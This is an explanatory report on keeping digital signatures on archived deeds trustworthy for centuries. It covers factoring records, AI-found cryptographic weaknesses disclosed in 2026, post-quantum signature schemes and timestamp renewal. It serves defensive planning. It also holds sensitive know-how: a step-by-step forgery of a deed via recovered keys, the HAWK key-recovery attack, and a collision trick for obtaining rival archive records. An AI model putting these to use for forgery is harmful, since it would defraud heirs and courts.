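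Factoring records used to fall slowly. LORIA's *Integer Factoring Records* dates the factoring of a 174-digit number to December 2003 and of the 232-digit RSA-768 to December 2009, and a later 829-bit record stood for more than six years. According to Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, Eric Lu factored the 862-bit RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. Scientific American first reported that he had seemingly not used AI, though accounts conflicted. Later reports credited Devin, the coding agent made by his employer, Cognition. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with help from Claude. In both cases, the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors.

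These records came from better engineering and spare hardware, and the underlying mathematics is decades old. By the usual formula for the sieve's running time, factoring a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one. Weis has estimated that the larger key would take about 2,000 GPU-years. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $35 million, and a company with 100,000 GPUs could do it in about a week. A 1,024-bit key is therefore no longer safe from a government or a large technology company.

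Breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key takes roughly a billion times as much work as breaking a 1,024-bit one. If the cost of computing halves every two years, it would take 60 years to make up that difference, so the trust's 2,048-bit signature would become breakable in the 2080s even without a quantum computer or a faster method of attack. A 3,072-bit key would add about 44 years. RSA keys have to grow much faster than digests to stay secure for the same amount of extra time.

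Most organisations stopped making 1,024-bit signatures long ago, but archives are full of old ones. Some official texts were also slow to change. Schneier found that page 921 of the December 2020 Brexit deal required 1,024-bit RSA and SHA-1 for emails carrying DNA profiles.

A forger may not need to factor the key. In September 2026, Schneier described a working version of a 2007 attack that forges 1,024-bit RSA signatures in 1,380 core-years, about half the computing time it took to factor RSA-250. The attack does not recover the private key, and it works only on signatures without the usual formatting, called padding, so it threatens few real documents.

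Bad key generation is a more common problem. According to a June 2026 report, researchers searched a large collection of real public keys and found RSA numbers containing regular blocks of zeros, which make them easy to factor. Some came from expired certificates for Yahoo and Verizon. Expiry protects a website, but not a document signed while the certificate was valid.

### The disclosures of December 2026

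On 30 November, Anthropic published its theoretical results on lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum schemes. The events that followed that week concerned different discoveries, which many people confused with the lattice results.

On 2 December, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director warned in a joint statement that AI firms had reported new findings affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies added that these findings "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA identified neither the companies nor the algorithms, according to *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* (Sabin, 2026).

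In guidance published the same day, the NSA told operators of national security systems to find and remove several methods it has not approved, some of them common on websites, in software signing and in cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance does not describe these methods as broken or weakened. It also allows 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. The NSA may have allowed this because it does not regard RSA as badly damaged, or it may simply have repeated its older rules, which included the same key size.

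According to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*, the guidance on signatures is that operators should set up post-quantum certification authorities, reissue their certificates, and re-sign their software. MeriTalk reported that they should prioritize the signatures that devices check at startup, because the keys for those may be impossible to replace after the device is sold.

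According to a timeline by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. Outsiders can't infer from this which algorithm has a weakness, because the NSA had just advised people to remove the weaker elliptic curves, and a company following that advice would make the same move without knowing of any attack.

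On 5 December, OpenAI published a joint statement with Anthropic saying that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in recent months. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so they are not programming errors that an update could fix. The companies had reported them to the US government, and confirmed that the agencies' statement of 2 December referred to them.

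The companies also said that:

- the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics;
- they are not an immediate threat to the public;
- they have no connection to Anthropic's lattice papers;
- both companies will finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

They did not name an algorithm, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Nobody outside a small group can tell whether the models found a full break that requires too much computation to run today or a moderate speed-up of a known attack, or which key sizes it would affect.

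The newest report, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (news agency AFP, in Khaleej Times, 6 December 2026), cites the New York Times as reporting that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The NSA did not immediately respond to AFP. The companies appear to be continuing the research, since they argued in their statement that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

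AI companies have a commercial interest in making their models sound powerful, so the statement of 5 December would be weak evidence on its own. The government's statement is stronger evidence, because three agencies had seen the findings and described them publicly three days earlier. The companies also promised to replace their own systems within about seven months, which would be a needless expense if they didn't believe their own claims.

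The closest precedent is the Flame malware, but its makers attacked a hash function that was already known to be weak. Here the public knows that an undisclosed attack exists but not what it targets, which makes it hard for an archive to decide when to renew its timestamps. The only safe assumption is that the attack could affect any RSA or elliptic-curve signature. Other laboratories could find the same weaknesses and may be less willing to report them.

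### Signing documents from the past

A signature on a stored record has to resist forgery for as long as the record matters, because people will go on relying on it. Most public discussion of quantum computers concerns secrets, and the NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. People often regard signatures as less urgent, because a signature that protects a login in 2026 is needed for only a second, and nobody gains by forging it in 2040.

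Suppose that in 2040 a distant relative of the trust's founder wants a deed that leaves him the land.

1. He gets the founder's public key from her certificate, which the trust has kept with the deed so that a court can check the signature.
2. He computes her private key with a quantum computer, or with some cheaper method that AI has found.
3. He writes a new deed, dates it 2026 and signs it.
4. He puts the file where someone will find it.

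The founder's own software could have produced the resulting signature, so no expert can tell it from a real one. The MD5 and SHA-1 forgers needed some contact with the signer beforehand, but the relative needs none and may not have been born in 2026. A better hash function doesn't help, since he signs a new digest. Destroying the private key after three years, as NIST suggests, doesn't help either, because he calculates it again from the public key.

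As with a stolen key, the genuine deed also becomes suspect, because the court has two deeds with valid signatures and no cryptographic reason to prefer either.

A timestamp from 2026 on the genuine deed would show which deed is real, as long as the relative can't forge one too. But today's timestamping authorities also mostly sign with RSA or elliptic curves. If he recovers an authority's old key, he can timestamp his deed with any date when the key was in use. With a certification authority's key, he can also issue a certificate for a person who never existed. A digest of the genuine deed that the trust printed in a newspaper in 2026 would still expose the forgery, because checking the deed against it depends only on the hash function.

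A hobbyist has already shown this on a small scale, using free software to factor the 512-bit keys of certification authorities that the Netscape browser trusted in the late 1990s, and then issuing new certificates with them. A 1999 copy of Netscape accepts these certificates if its clock is set to a date before the authorities' own certificates expired in 2003. Nobody uses that browser for anything important, but a court checking an old signature similarly asks whether the certificate was valid on the date in the document.

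Early quantum computers may be well suited to this kind of forgery, even if they are slow. Babbush and colleagues distinguish fast machines, which could break a key within the few minutes it takes to confirm a Bitcoin payment, from slow ones, such as those made of trapped atoms. Slow machines can attack only keys that have been public for a long time. An archive's keys always have been, so someone forging a deed can spend months breaking the key.

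Babbush and colleagues count more than 1.7 million bitcoins protected by an old type of transaction that exposes the public key. Living owners can move their coins to safer keys, but nobody can move coins whose owners have died or lost their private keys. The founder's deed has the same problem, because she will not be there to sign it again with a better algorithm.

### The migration deadlines

Press accounts give 2030, 2031 or 2035 as the US deadline for adopting post-quantum cryptography. All three dates are real but apply to different things.

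The oldest deadline, 2035, goes back to a memorandum that President Biden issued in May 2022, according to the law firm Skadden (2026). The others come from the White House's executive order of 22 June 2026, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). Two days later Vought, the White House budget director, sent agencies a memorandum that implements the order and keeps 2035 for the remaining systems.

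| What has to change | Deadline | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Key establishment (agreeing on encryption keys) in high-value and high-impact federal systems | 31 December 2030 | Executive order |
| Digital signatures in the same systems | 31 December 2031 | Executive order |
| Contractors' compliance with NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones | 31 December 2030 | Rule that the order tells regulators to propose |
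| Remaining federal systems | 2035 | Vought's memorandum |

Neither document covers national security systems, which follow the NSA's own schedule. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that new purchases for those systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. The same article wrongly reports that the whole federal deadline is moving from 2035 to 2030. The 2030 date applies to key establishment in the most important systems. An Associated Press story carried by WPXI gives a shared American and British goal of "the start of 2031". Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* lists British targets of a migration plan by 2028 and completion by 2035.

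NIST's dates are also separate, because they apply to algorithms. According to Long and colleagues, its draft plan would discourage public-key algorithms at the 112-bit security level, which includes RSA-2048, after 2030 and forbid them after 2035. Some companies intend to move sooner. Sabin reports that in March 2026, well before the December disclosures, Google brought its recommended date forward to 2029.

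Giving signatures a year longer than encryption makes sense for live systems but is a poor guide for archives. In a live system, an eavesdropper can store today's traffic to decrypt later, but nobody can forge a login that has already happened. The executive order does not require agencies to protect records they have already signed, so an agency could meet every date in the table and still have only RSA signatures to authenticate its files from 2026. Those files need new timestamps before RSA fails, which may happen before 2031.

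## Post-quantum signatures and how far to trust them

NIST's 2024 post-quantum signature standards come from two families. ML-DSA relies on high-dimensional grids called lattices, and SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. Cloudflare's *Why we cannot wait for better post-quantum signature algorithms* calls ML-DSA the best all-round standard available, and it will probably replace RSA and elliptic curves on most websites. But a website's signature has to resist forgery for only a few seconds, while the signature on the founder's deed has to resist it for much longer.

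### Lattice signatures

A lattice is an endless regular grid of points, consisting of every point that whole-number combinations of a short list of arrows can reach. For example, the arrows (17, 16) and (21, 21) are long, but four copies of the second minus five of the first give (−1, 4), which is only about four units long. A pupil can find that short arrow in two dimensions, but in several hundred dimensions the best practical methods take time that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

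ML-DSA hides a secret in equations that are slightly wrong. Suppose the secret numbers are x = 2 and y = −1, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 97. The public key contains these two equations, each with an error of one:

- 35x + 62y ≈ 9 (the true value is 8)
- 51x + 20y ≈ 81 (the true value is 82)

An attacker who treats the equations as exact gets x = 26 and y = 59, which is useless. He has to find small numbers that nearly fit, which amounts to finding a lattice point unusually close to a given point. Cryptographers call this problem learning with errors, or LWE. The smallest version of ML-DSA has 1,024 equations with 1,024 unknowns.

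In matrix form, the public key consists of a table of numbers A and the results t = As + e, where s is the secret and e the errors. Signing works roughly like this:

1. The founder's software picks a random list y of fairly small numbers, computes Ay and rounds the result.
2. It hashes the rounded result together with the deed to get a challenge c.
3. It computes z = y + cs. If z might reveal something about s, it discards everything and starts again.
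4. The signature is z and c.

The court computes Az − ct, which equals Ay − ce. Since ce is small, this rounds to the same value as Ay, and hashing that value with the deed should give c again. A forger could easily find some z that solves the equation, but its entries would be large, and the court rejects any z with large entries. Finding a small z without knowing s is a second lattice problem, which must also stay hard.

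To save space and time, ML-DSA builds the matrix A from blocks in which the first row of 256 numbers determines the other 255 rows. PQShield (2026) describes the resulting problem, Module-LWE, as a structured variant of LWE that balances efficiency with security. The structure makes ML-DSA practical, but an attacker might be able to exploit this extra regularity, which unstructured lattices don't have.

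### Signing with nothing but a hash function

In 1979 Leslie Lamport described a signature that needs only a hash function. To sign one deed:

1. For each of the 256 bits in a digest, the founder's software picks two random secret values, one to stand for 0 and the other for 1.
2. It hashes all 512 secrets and publishes the results as the public key.
3. It hashes the deed and, for each bit of the digest, reveals the secret that stands for that bit.
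4. The court hashes the deed and each revealed secret, and compares the results with the public key.

Changing a clause changes about half the bits of the digest. For each changed bit, the forger needs a secret that the founder never revealed, and to get it he has to find a preimage.

The key is good for only one signature. After two signatures, a forger knows both secrets at about half the positions and needs a deed whose digest matches the founder's at the remaining 128, which still takes 2^128 attempts. After five signatures, he is missing one of the secrets at only about 16 positions, and 2^16 attempts take a fraction of a second.

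A hash tree turns many one-time keys into one long-lived key. The software makes, say, a million one-time keys and builds a tree over their public keys. The root is the founder's public key. Each signature contains a one-time signature plus the 20 digests that connect its one-time key to the root. Standards such as LMS work this way. The signer must never use a one-time key twice, which is a dangerous weakness because restoring a computer from last week's backup could be enough to cause reuse.

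SLH-DSA avoids the problem by having so many keys that it can pick one at random. Its smallest version has 2^63 positions at the bottom of the tree, far more than anyone could compute, so it splits the tree into seven layers of small trees. One-time keys in each layer sign the roots of the trees below, and the software generates only the trees it needs from a short secret seed. Two signatures may occasionally use the same position, so the bottom of the tree uses a type of signature that tolerates some reuse. It has 14 sets of 4,096 secrets, and the deed's digest selects one secret from each set to reveal. If the founder used the same position twice, the chance that a forged deed would select only revealed secrets would still be about 1 in 2^154.

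The size of the signature follows from this design. SLH-DSA uses 16-byte values and a shorter kind of one-time signature, which encodes four bits at a time by hashing a secret repeatedly. Each one-time signature takes 560 bytes, so seven take 3,920. The digests that connect the layers take 1,008 bytes, the reusable part takes 2,912 and a random value takes 16, for a total of 7,856 bytes.

Cloudflare's figures from June 2026 give the cost of each approach. HAWK is a former candidate.

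| Signature | What must stay hard | Public key, bytes | Signature, bytes | Signing time (ML-DSA = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | Elliptic-curve problem | 32 | 64 | 0.15 |
| RSA-2048 | Factoring | 272 | 256 | 80 |
| ML-DSA-44 | Structured-lattice problems | 1,312 | 2,420 | 1 |
| HAWK-512 | Recognising a disguised lattice | 1,024 | 555 | 0.25 |
| LMS, about a million signatures | Attacks on the hash function | 48 | 1,112 | 2.9 |
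| SLH-DSA-128s | Attacks on the hash function | 32 | 7,856 | 14,000 |
| SLH-DSA-128-24 | Attacks on the hash function | 32 | 3,856 | 7,000,000 |

The last row shows one of a set of smaller variants that NIST drafted in April 2026 for keys that sign fewer than 2^24 (about 16.8 million) times. If ML-DSA takes a tenth of a millisecond to sign, this variant takes about twelve minutes. That is too slow for a website but acceptable for a trust that signs a handful of deeds in a generation.

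### Rainbow and SIKE

Two schemes failed in 2022, after years in NIST's first post-quantum contest. Rainbow, a finalist for signatures, hid its secret in a system of quadratic equations. It was based on an older scheme called UOV and added layers to make the keys smaller. In February 2022 Ward Beullens showed how to exploit those layers to recover a key for Rainbow's smallest version in about 53 hours on a laptop. UOV, which dates from 1999, survived and is again a candidate.

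That July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a scheme for establishing encryption keys rather than signing. SIKE relied on secret maps between elliptic curves, and each user published where their map sent certain points. Castryck and Decru combined those points with a theorem from 1997 to recover the secret in about an hour on a laptop. According to Cloudflare, NIST had asked for another round of evaluation instead of selecting SIKE because cryptographers already had doubts about these points. SIKE is therefore a slightly unfair example of a trusted scheme failing without warning.

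### HAWK and the overlooked symmetry

HAWK was a lattice signature designed to be smaller than ML-DSA. It disguises the simplest lattice, the points whose coordinates are whole numbers. The public key gives the lengths of a set of long vectors that generate the lattice, and the angles between them. Anyone who can work out how to rotate the vectors back onto the ordinary grid has the private key. Finding that rotation is the lattice isomorphism problem, which is newer and less studied than the problems behind ML-DSA.

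A symmetry, or automorphism, of a lattice is a rotation or reflection that maps the lattice onto itself. HAWK's lattice has some obvious symmetries that don't help an attacker. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved that an attacker who knew just one other symmetry could reduce key recovery to a problem of at most half the size, though at the time nobody had shown how to find one. Ludo Pulles, one of HAWK's designers, presented the result at NIST's conference that September. He said in his slides that HAWK had already "dodged two bullets", referring to two attacks that work on close relatives of its lattice.

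The missing step came from Claude Mythos Preview. HAWK's lattice consists of polynomials, and reversing the sign of every odd-numbered coefficient maps the whole-number grid onto itself. The public key disguises the grid, so an attacker doesn't know what the reversal looks like there. In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis (2026) showed that the disguised reversal is the shortest arrow in a second lattice, which anyone can compute from the public key. That lattice is nearly an ordinary grid, and a known method for such grids finds the arrow by searching in about half as many dimensions as an attack on HAWK needed before, or 257 dimensions for HAWK-512.

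| Version | Estimated cost before | Estimated cost after |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a challenge size | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

The estimates for the two larger versions count logic gates, according to The Hacker News (2026), so they are not directly comparable with the first row. Anthropic described the attack as cutting HAWK's key strength in half, which is fair for the number of dimensions, but the exponents in the table fell by between 28% and 41%. Breaking HAWK-512 is still far from feasible. However, *Beyond LWE* (2026) reports that a HAWK-256 key was broken within hours on a single server, which shows that the method works.

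Finding and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not a lattice specialist, and mostly advised on organising the work. One AI agent rejected the key idea as infeasible, and a second agent found a way to make it work. Experts had not found the attack in two years of review in NIST's contest, although van Gent and Pulles had described almost exactly what to look for.

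Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the weakness in June and published it on 28 July 2026. The designers withdrew HAWK from the contest the next day. Doubling the key size would have restored its security but removed most of the reasons to choose it. The weakness does not affect ML-DSA or Falcon, a lattice signature that NIST is about to standardise.

### The lattice papers of November 2026

ML-DSA has had far more scrutiny than HAWK, but most of it has concerned attacks by ordinary computers. Schneier (2024) warned about this gap in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, after Yilei Chen published a quantum attack on lattices, which turned out to contain an error. Schneier pointed out that lattices repeat regularly, and that Shor's algorithm breaks RSA by finding a hidden repetition.

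More warnings followed in 2026. *Peer-Reviewed CRYPTO 2026 Paper Just Gave ML-KEM’s Foundation a New Quantum Target* (2026) reports that Weiqiang Wen and Jinwei Zheng proved that a quantum computer can solve Module-LWE efficiently if and only if it can efficiently solve a certain hidden-shift problem. That August, Daniel Simon, whose earlier work inspired Shor's algorithm, circulated a draft algorithm for a closely related problem. Other researchers have since published a theorem that appears to rule out his approach.

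Anthropic's four papers of 30 November went further. An unreleased Claude model found the results, and AI models wrote proofs that a computer can check. The main paper presents a quantum algorithm that solves some versions of Module-LWE in quasi-polynomial time. It covers lattices made from a small number of blocks, of the general type used in ML-DSA and in ML-KEM, the companion standard for establishing encryption keys.

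Quasi-polynomial time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size n but far more slowly than an exponential. A quasi-polynomial attack can still be too slow to use at practical sizes. Suppose an exponential attack takes 2^(n/2) operations and a quasi-polynomial one takes 2^((log₂ n)^4). At n = 256, the exponential attack takes 2^128 operations and the quasi-polynomial one takes 2^4,096. The quasi-polynomial attack becomes faster only when n passes about 200,000.

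IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) reports that the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, several of whom had seen the results on 16 November, found that even 2^1000 quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest version of ML-DSA. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives the figure as 2^1000 qubits, which would need more atoms than the observable universe contains. The accounts disagree about the unit, but the attack is infeasible in either case.

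The algorithm's advantage also grows with block size, but ML-DSA always uses blocks of 256, and its stronger versions use more of them. The panel expects somebody to improve the attack soon, and says the improvements will matter if they make the actual standards easier to break.

The other three papers are better news, though only for unstructured lattices. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026), they link lattice problems to one another and refine estimates of how well existing methods work. A proof that solving LWE would also solve a second, well-studied problem is reassuring, because a fast attack on LWE would then have to solve both. Anthropic also reported finding no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better conventional attack on either type. How reassuring this is depends on how thoroughly the models searched,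 and the panel asked AI companies to publish what they attempted and how much effort it took. A trust still can't easily benefit, because NIST has not standardized a signature that uses unstructured lattices.

Attacks that run on ordinary computers have advanced separately. In October, *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) covered seven lattice schemes from NIST's contest, but left the cost at real key sizes for later work. The panel also mentioned recent attacks of this kind on structured lattices that are slightly faster than exponential. These attacks build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-held assumption about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. None of this threatens ML-DSA today, but it is a lot of progress for one year.

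Anthropic still considers ML-DSA one of the strongest public-key algorithms available, but said the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) takes its title from a description of the release by Mert Mumtaz, who runs a cryptocurrency infrastructure company. He is right about a payment made this week, but the lower long-term confidence is what matters for a deed that must still convince a court in 2326.

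### What the panel and NIST advised

The panel recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. In its statement, which Zvi quotes at length, it also advised organisations to:

- choose the highest security level that each application can support;
- combine schemes that rely on different mathematics;
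- build systems in which they can quickly replace a single scheme.

It asked NIST to standardise more kinds of public-key scheme, even if they are less efficient.

NIST replied on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. It promised a faster timetable for retiring the older algorithms but gave no dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. It was also responding to the separate, unpublished findings about cryptography already in use. The advice suits organisations that can replace a scheme when it weakens. The founder can't replace her signature after her death, so her choice in 2026 matters more.

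### Two signatures on one deed

The founder can follow the panel's second suggestion by signing the deed with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. If a court requires both signatures, an attacker must forge both to fool it, so the combination is at least as strong as the stronger scheme.

That reasoning fails if the court accepts either signature alone, because a forger then needs to break only the weaker scheme. If a distant relative of the founder broke ML-DSA in 2070, he could sign a false deed with it, leave out the SLH-DSA signature and claim that she had signed only once that day. To prevent this, her certificate should list both keys and state that her deeds always have both signatures. The certificate itself also needs both signatures, because otherwise the relative could forge one that requires only ML-DSA.

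The two schemes should also fail for unrelated reasons. If each had, say, a 10% chance of failing within a century and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 1%. The chance would be higher for a pair such as ML-DSA and Falcon, because both use structured lattices and one discovery might damage both. ML-DSA with RSA is a common choice for the next few years because it protects against an early flaw in ML-DSA, but RSA will add no protection once somebody has a large quantum computer.

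Even ML-DSA and SLH-DSA can share a weakness, because both hash the deed. If the software hashes it once and gives the digest to both schemes, a single second preimage defeats both signatures. Letting each scheme hash the whole file itself is safer. ML-DSA uses the scrambling routine from SHA-3, while SLH-DSA has versions that use SHA-2 and others that use SHA-3. With the SHA-2 version, a flaw in one hash design leaves intact the signature that relies on the other.

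Signing with two algorithms does not protect against a thief who copies both private keys from the founder's laptop, or against undisclosed attacks on both schemes. It also does not show when she signed.

### Choosing for a century

If the trust can have only one signature, it should be hash-based. The only mathematical assumption behind SLH-DSA is that its hash function is sound, and every practical signature on a long file needs a sound hash function anyway. ML-DSA also depends on two lattice problems being hard.

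SLH-DSA also mixes fresh random bits into the file before hashing it, so an outsider who can find collisions still can't forge a signature without something close to a preimage or second preimage. That was a good design choice, since MD5 lost its collision resistance in 2004 but still has almost all its resistance to preimages. A similar scheme built on MD5 in 1992 would probably still resist every published attack. Lattice problems have no comparable record, and Cloudflare notes that attacks on them have been slowly improving, which has pushed signature sizes up.

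Hash-based designs can still contain mistakes. In 2022 Ray Perlner, John Kelsey and David Cooper of NIST found an attack on the strongest SHA-256 versions of SPHINCS+, the scheme that became SLH-DSA. The attack exploited SHA-256's chain structure to remove about 40 bits of security, though a forgery would still have taken about 2^215 operations. The repair was simple because the flaw lay in how the scheme used the hash function, and the final standard uses SHA-512 in the affected places.

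SLH-DSA's size and speed, the usual objections to it, hardly matter here. Its smallest version has 128 bits of security. If computing costs halve every two years, as in the earlier estimates, forgeries become affordable around 2154, more than a century from now but before the court hearing. The 256-bit version moves that date to about 2410 and has a signature of 29,792 bytes. Adding the strongest ML-DSA signature brings the total to 34,419 bytes, less than a small photograph, so the founder has little reason not to use both.

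## Evidence records and the renewal of timestamps

The founder's two signatures don't show when she signed, and either may fail before 2326. Archives deal with both problems by timestamping a file when they receive it and adding more timestamps for as long as they keep it. Gondrom and colleagues standardised this procedure in 2007 as the Evidence Record Syntax. They intended it for signed documents that people must keep for 30 years or more, but nothing in the method limits it to decades.

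A timestamp signed with RSA in 2000 can no longer be trusted once somebody can forge RSA signatures, unless a later timestamp made with a stronger algorithm proves that the first one existed before such forgery was possible.

### Two kinds of renewal

Timestamp renewal is due when the signing algorithm or key length of the latest timestamp is about to become unsafe, or when the authority's certificate is about to expire. Let T be the latest timestamp and H the archive's hash function:

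1. The archive collects the certificates and revocation notices that a court will need to check T, and stores them with T.
2. It computes H(T).
3. It gets a new timestamp on H(T) from an authority that uses a stronger key or algorithm, and adds it to the record.

The archive can renew a timestamp without opening the file it covers. It can also put a million old timestamps into one hash tree and renew them all with a single new timestamp.

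Hash-tree renewal is due when H itself is weakening. The archive picks a new hash function, H′. For each file d(i), with all its earlier evidence E(i), it computes:

- h(i) = H′(d(i)), the new digest of the file;
- a(i) = H′(E(i)), a digest of every earlier timestamp and hash-tree path for that file;
- c(i) = H′(h(i) + a(i)), where the plus sign means joining the two digests end to end, with the smaller value first.

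It then builds a new hash tree from the values c(i) and gets a timestamp for the root.

This renewal needs every original file. The oldest timestamp contains only H(d). If a forger can find a different file with the same digest under H, that file fits the oldest timestamp and therefore the whole chain, however strong the later signatures are. Hashing T with a better function doesn't help, because T still refers to the file through the weak digest. The archive has to hash the file again while the old digest can still identify the right one, and it should check the file against that digest first. Otherwise it may put a fresh timestamp on a file that an insider or a failing disk changed years earlier, and a court will discover the mismatch later.

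*Extensible Markup Language Evidence Record Syntax (XMLERS)* (Jerman Blazic, Saljic and Gondrom, 2011) adapted the method to XML, a common text format for structured data. Where several files belong together, such as a deed and a separate signature file, the XML version computes one value for the group, H′(h(1), …, h(n), a), whereas the 2007 version computes c for each file. Under its rule for choosing between the operations, the archive does a timestamp renewal if the new timestamp uses the same hash function as the last one, and a hash-tree renewal if it uses a different one. An archive may therefore have to reread all its files just because its timestamping authority has upgraded its hash function.

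The two operations take very different amounts of time. *Renewal of timestamps (resigning)*, a manual from the German company T-Systems for its archiving software, describes a default of one timestamp a day, which covers everything that arrived that day. After 30 years, such an archive has at most about 11,000 timestamps. Renewing each one takes a few seconds, so at five seconds each, the whole job takes about 15 hours. Just reading a petabyte of files at one gigabyte per second takes about 12 days, and reading files from tape in a vault may take far longer.

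The record also ties the archive to the exact bits of each file. If the archive converts an old word-processor document to a modern format, the digest no longer matches, so the archive has to keep the original as well. Encrypted files cause a similar problem, because the archive can't switch to a stronger cipher without losing the proof. Gondrom and colleagues suggest that a notary could certify such a conversion, which means trusting the notary.

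### One file from 2000 to 2035

Suppose the founder's land comes with a boundary survey that a surveyor signed in 2000. Let d be the survey together with his signature. The county archive got an ordinary timestamp for d that year and adopted evidence records in 2007. The standard allows this because an existing timestamp can serve as the first link. For the early years, the example uses the sample cut-off dates that Gondrom and colleagues give, 2008 for 1,024-bit RSA and 2010 for SHA-1.

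| Year | Operation | New timestamp covers | Signature | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | First timestamp, T1 | SHA-1(d) | RSA-1024 | Survey arrives |
| 2007 | Timestamp renewal, T2 | SHA-1(T1) | RSA-2048 | RSA-1024 ends in 2008 |
| 2009 | Hash-tree renewal, T3 | SHA-256(SHA-256(d) + SHA-256(T1, T2)) | RSA-2048 | SHA-1 ends in 2010 |
| 2018 | Timestamp renewal, T4 | SHA-256(T3) | RSA-3072 | Certificate for T3 is about to expire |
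| 2027 | Timestamp renewal, T5 | SHA-256(T4) | SLH-DSA | Quantum computers threaten RSA |

The archive reads the survey only in 2000 and 2009. Moving to a post-quantum signature in 2027 takes just an ordinary timestamp renewal, because SHA-256 is still sound.

In 2035 a neighbour disputes the boundary, and a court checks the record. Weinert, Demirel and colleagues (2017), in *MoPS*, describe the reasoning as running from the newest link to the oldest:

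1. T5 has a valid SLH-DSA signature, and the court still trusts that algorithm in 2035. T5 covers the digest of T4, so T4 existed in 2027.
2. RSA-3072 was still sound in 2027, so nobody could have forged T4 by then. T4 shows that T3 existed in 2018.
3. RSA-2048 was sound in 2018, so T3 is genuine too. The court hashes the survey and the two older timestamps with SHA-256 and gets the digest in T3. All three therefore existed in 2009.
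4. RSA-2048 and SHA-1 were acceptable in 2009, so T2 is genuine and T1 existed in 2007.
5. RSA-1024 was acceptable in 2007, so T1 is genuine. The survey's SHA-1 digest matches, so the survey existed in 2000.

At each step, the court asks whether an algorithm was sound on the date of the next timestamp. Only T5 has to be secure on the day of the hearing, even if anyone with a quantum computer could forge T1 to T4 in 2035. The archive therefore only has to watch the most recent timestamp.

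The court also needs a reliable history of when each algorithm stopped being safe. An evidence record can include a list of such dates, but no timestamp protects the list, so the court has to check the dates elsewhere.

### What a late renewal costs

Now suppose that the archive misses the 2027 renewal, a quantum computer breaks RSA in 2031, and the archive gets its SLH-DSA timestamp in 2033. That timestamp shows only that T4 existed in 2033, when a forger could have made T4 and the three timestamps before it in an afternoon. The record once proved that the survey existed in 2000, but it now proves only that the survey existed in 2033, and no later renewal can restore proof of the earlier date.

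Missing an official date isn't always so serious. If the archive had skipped the 2007 renewal, T1 would have been a year past its cut-off when the hash-tree renewal covered it in 2009. But the largest RSA number publicly factored by the end of 2009 had 768 bits, so a 1,024-bit timestamp was almost certainly still sound that year. A program that strictly follows the standard would reject the record, although a judge who hears expert evidence might accept it.

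### What a collision does to an archived file

The standard also requires a hash-tree renewal before the old hash function becomes insecure, but an honestly made file remains safe long after the first collision. The surveyor finished his file in 2000, so anyone who wants to move the boundary needs a second preimage, and nobody has published a practical way to find one even for MD5. If the county archive had used SHA-1 until 2020, three years after the first public collision, nobody could have altered the survey undetected by any published method.

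The exception is an author who prepared two colliding files, archived one and kept the other. Buldas and Laur (2006), in *Do Broken Hash Functions Affect the Security of Time-Stamping Schemes?*, argue that this is not an attack on timestamping, because both files existed when the authority stamped their shared digest and the timestamp is therefore true of both. They are right about what a timestamp guarantees, but if the files are two versions of a deed, a court needs to know which one the parties agreed on, and the timestamp can't show that.

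A hash-tree renewal doesn't stop the dishonest author from using the twin either. The archive's new SHA-256 digest matches only the honest file, so he can no longer substitute the twin in that archive's record. But he can take a copy of the original timestamp to a second archive and request a hash-tree renewal there that covers the twin and the timestamp. Both files then have complete and valid records going back to 2000. Preventing this requires a safeguard from the start, such as timestamping the file under two different hash functions.

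Collisions can also let someone claim to have known something before they did. Buldas and Laur describe an attacker who uses Joux's method of chaining collisions to make many versions of a file with the same digest. He timestamps the digest and later shows whichever version suits him. They say this didn't yet allow anyone to backdate meaningful documents. In November 2007, however, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger announced an MD5 digest as their prediction of the next US president. They had prepared twelve PDF files with that digest, each naming a different winner.

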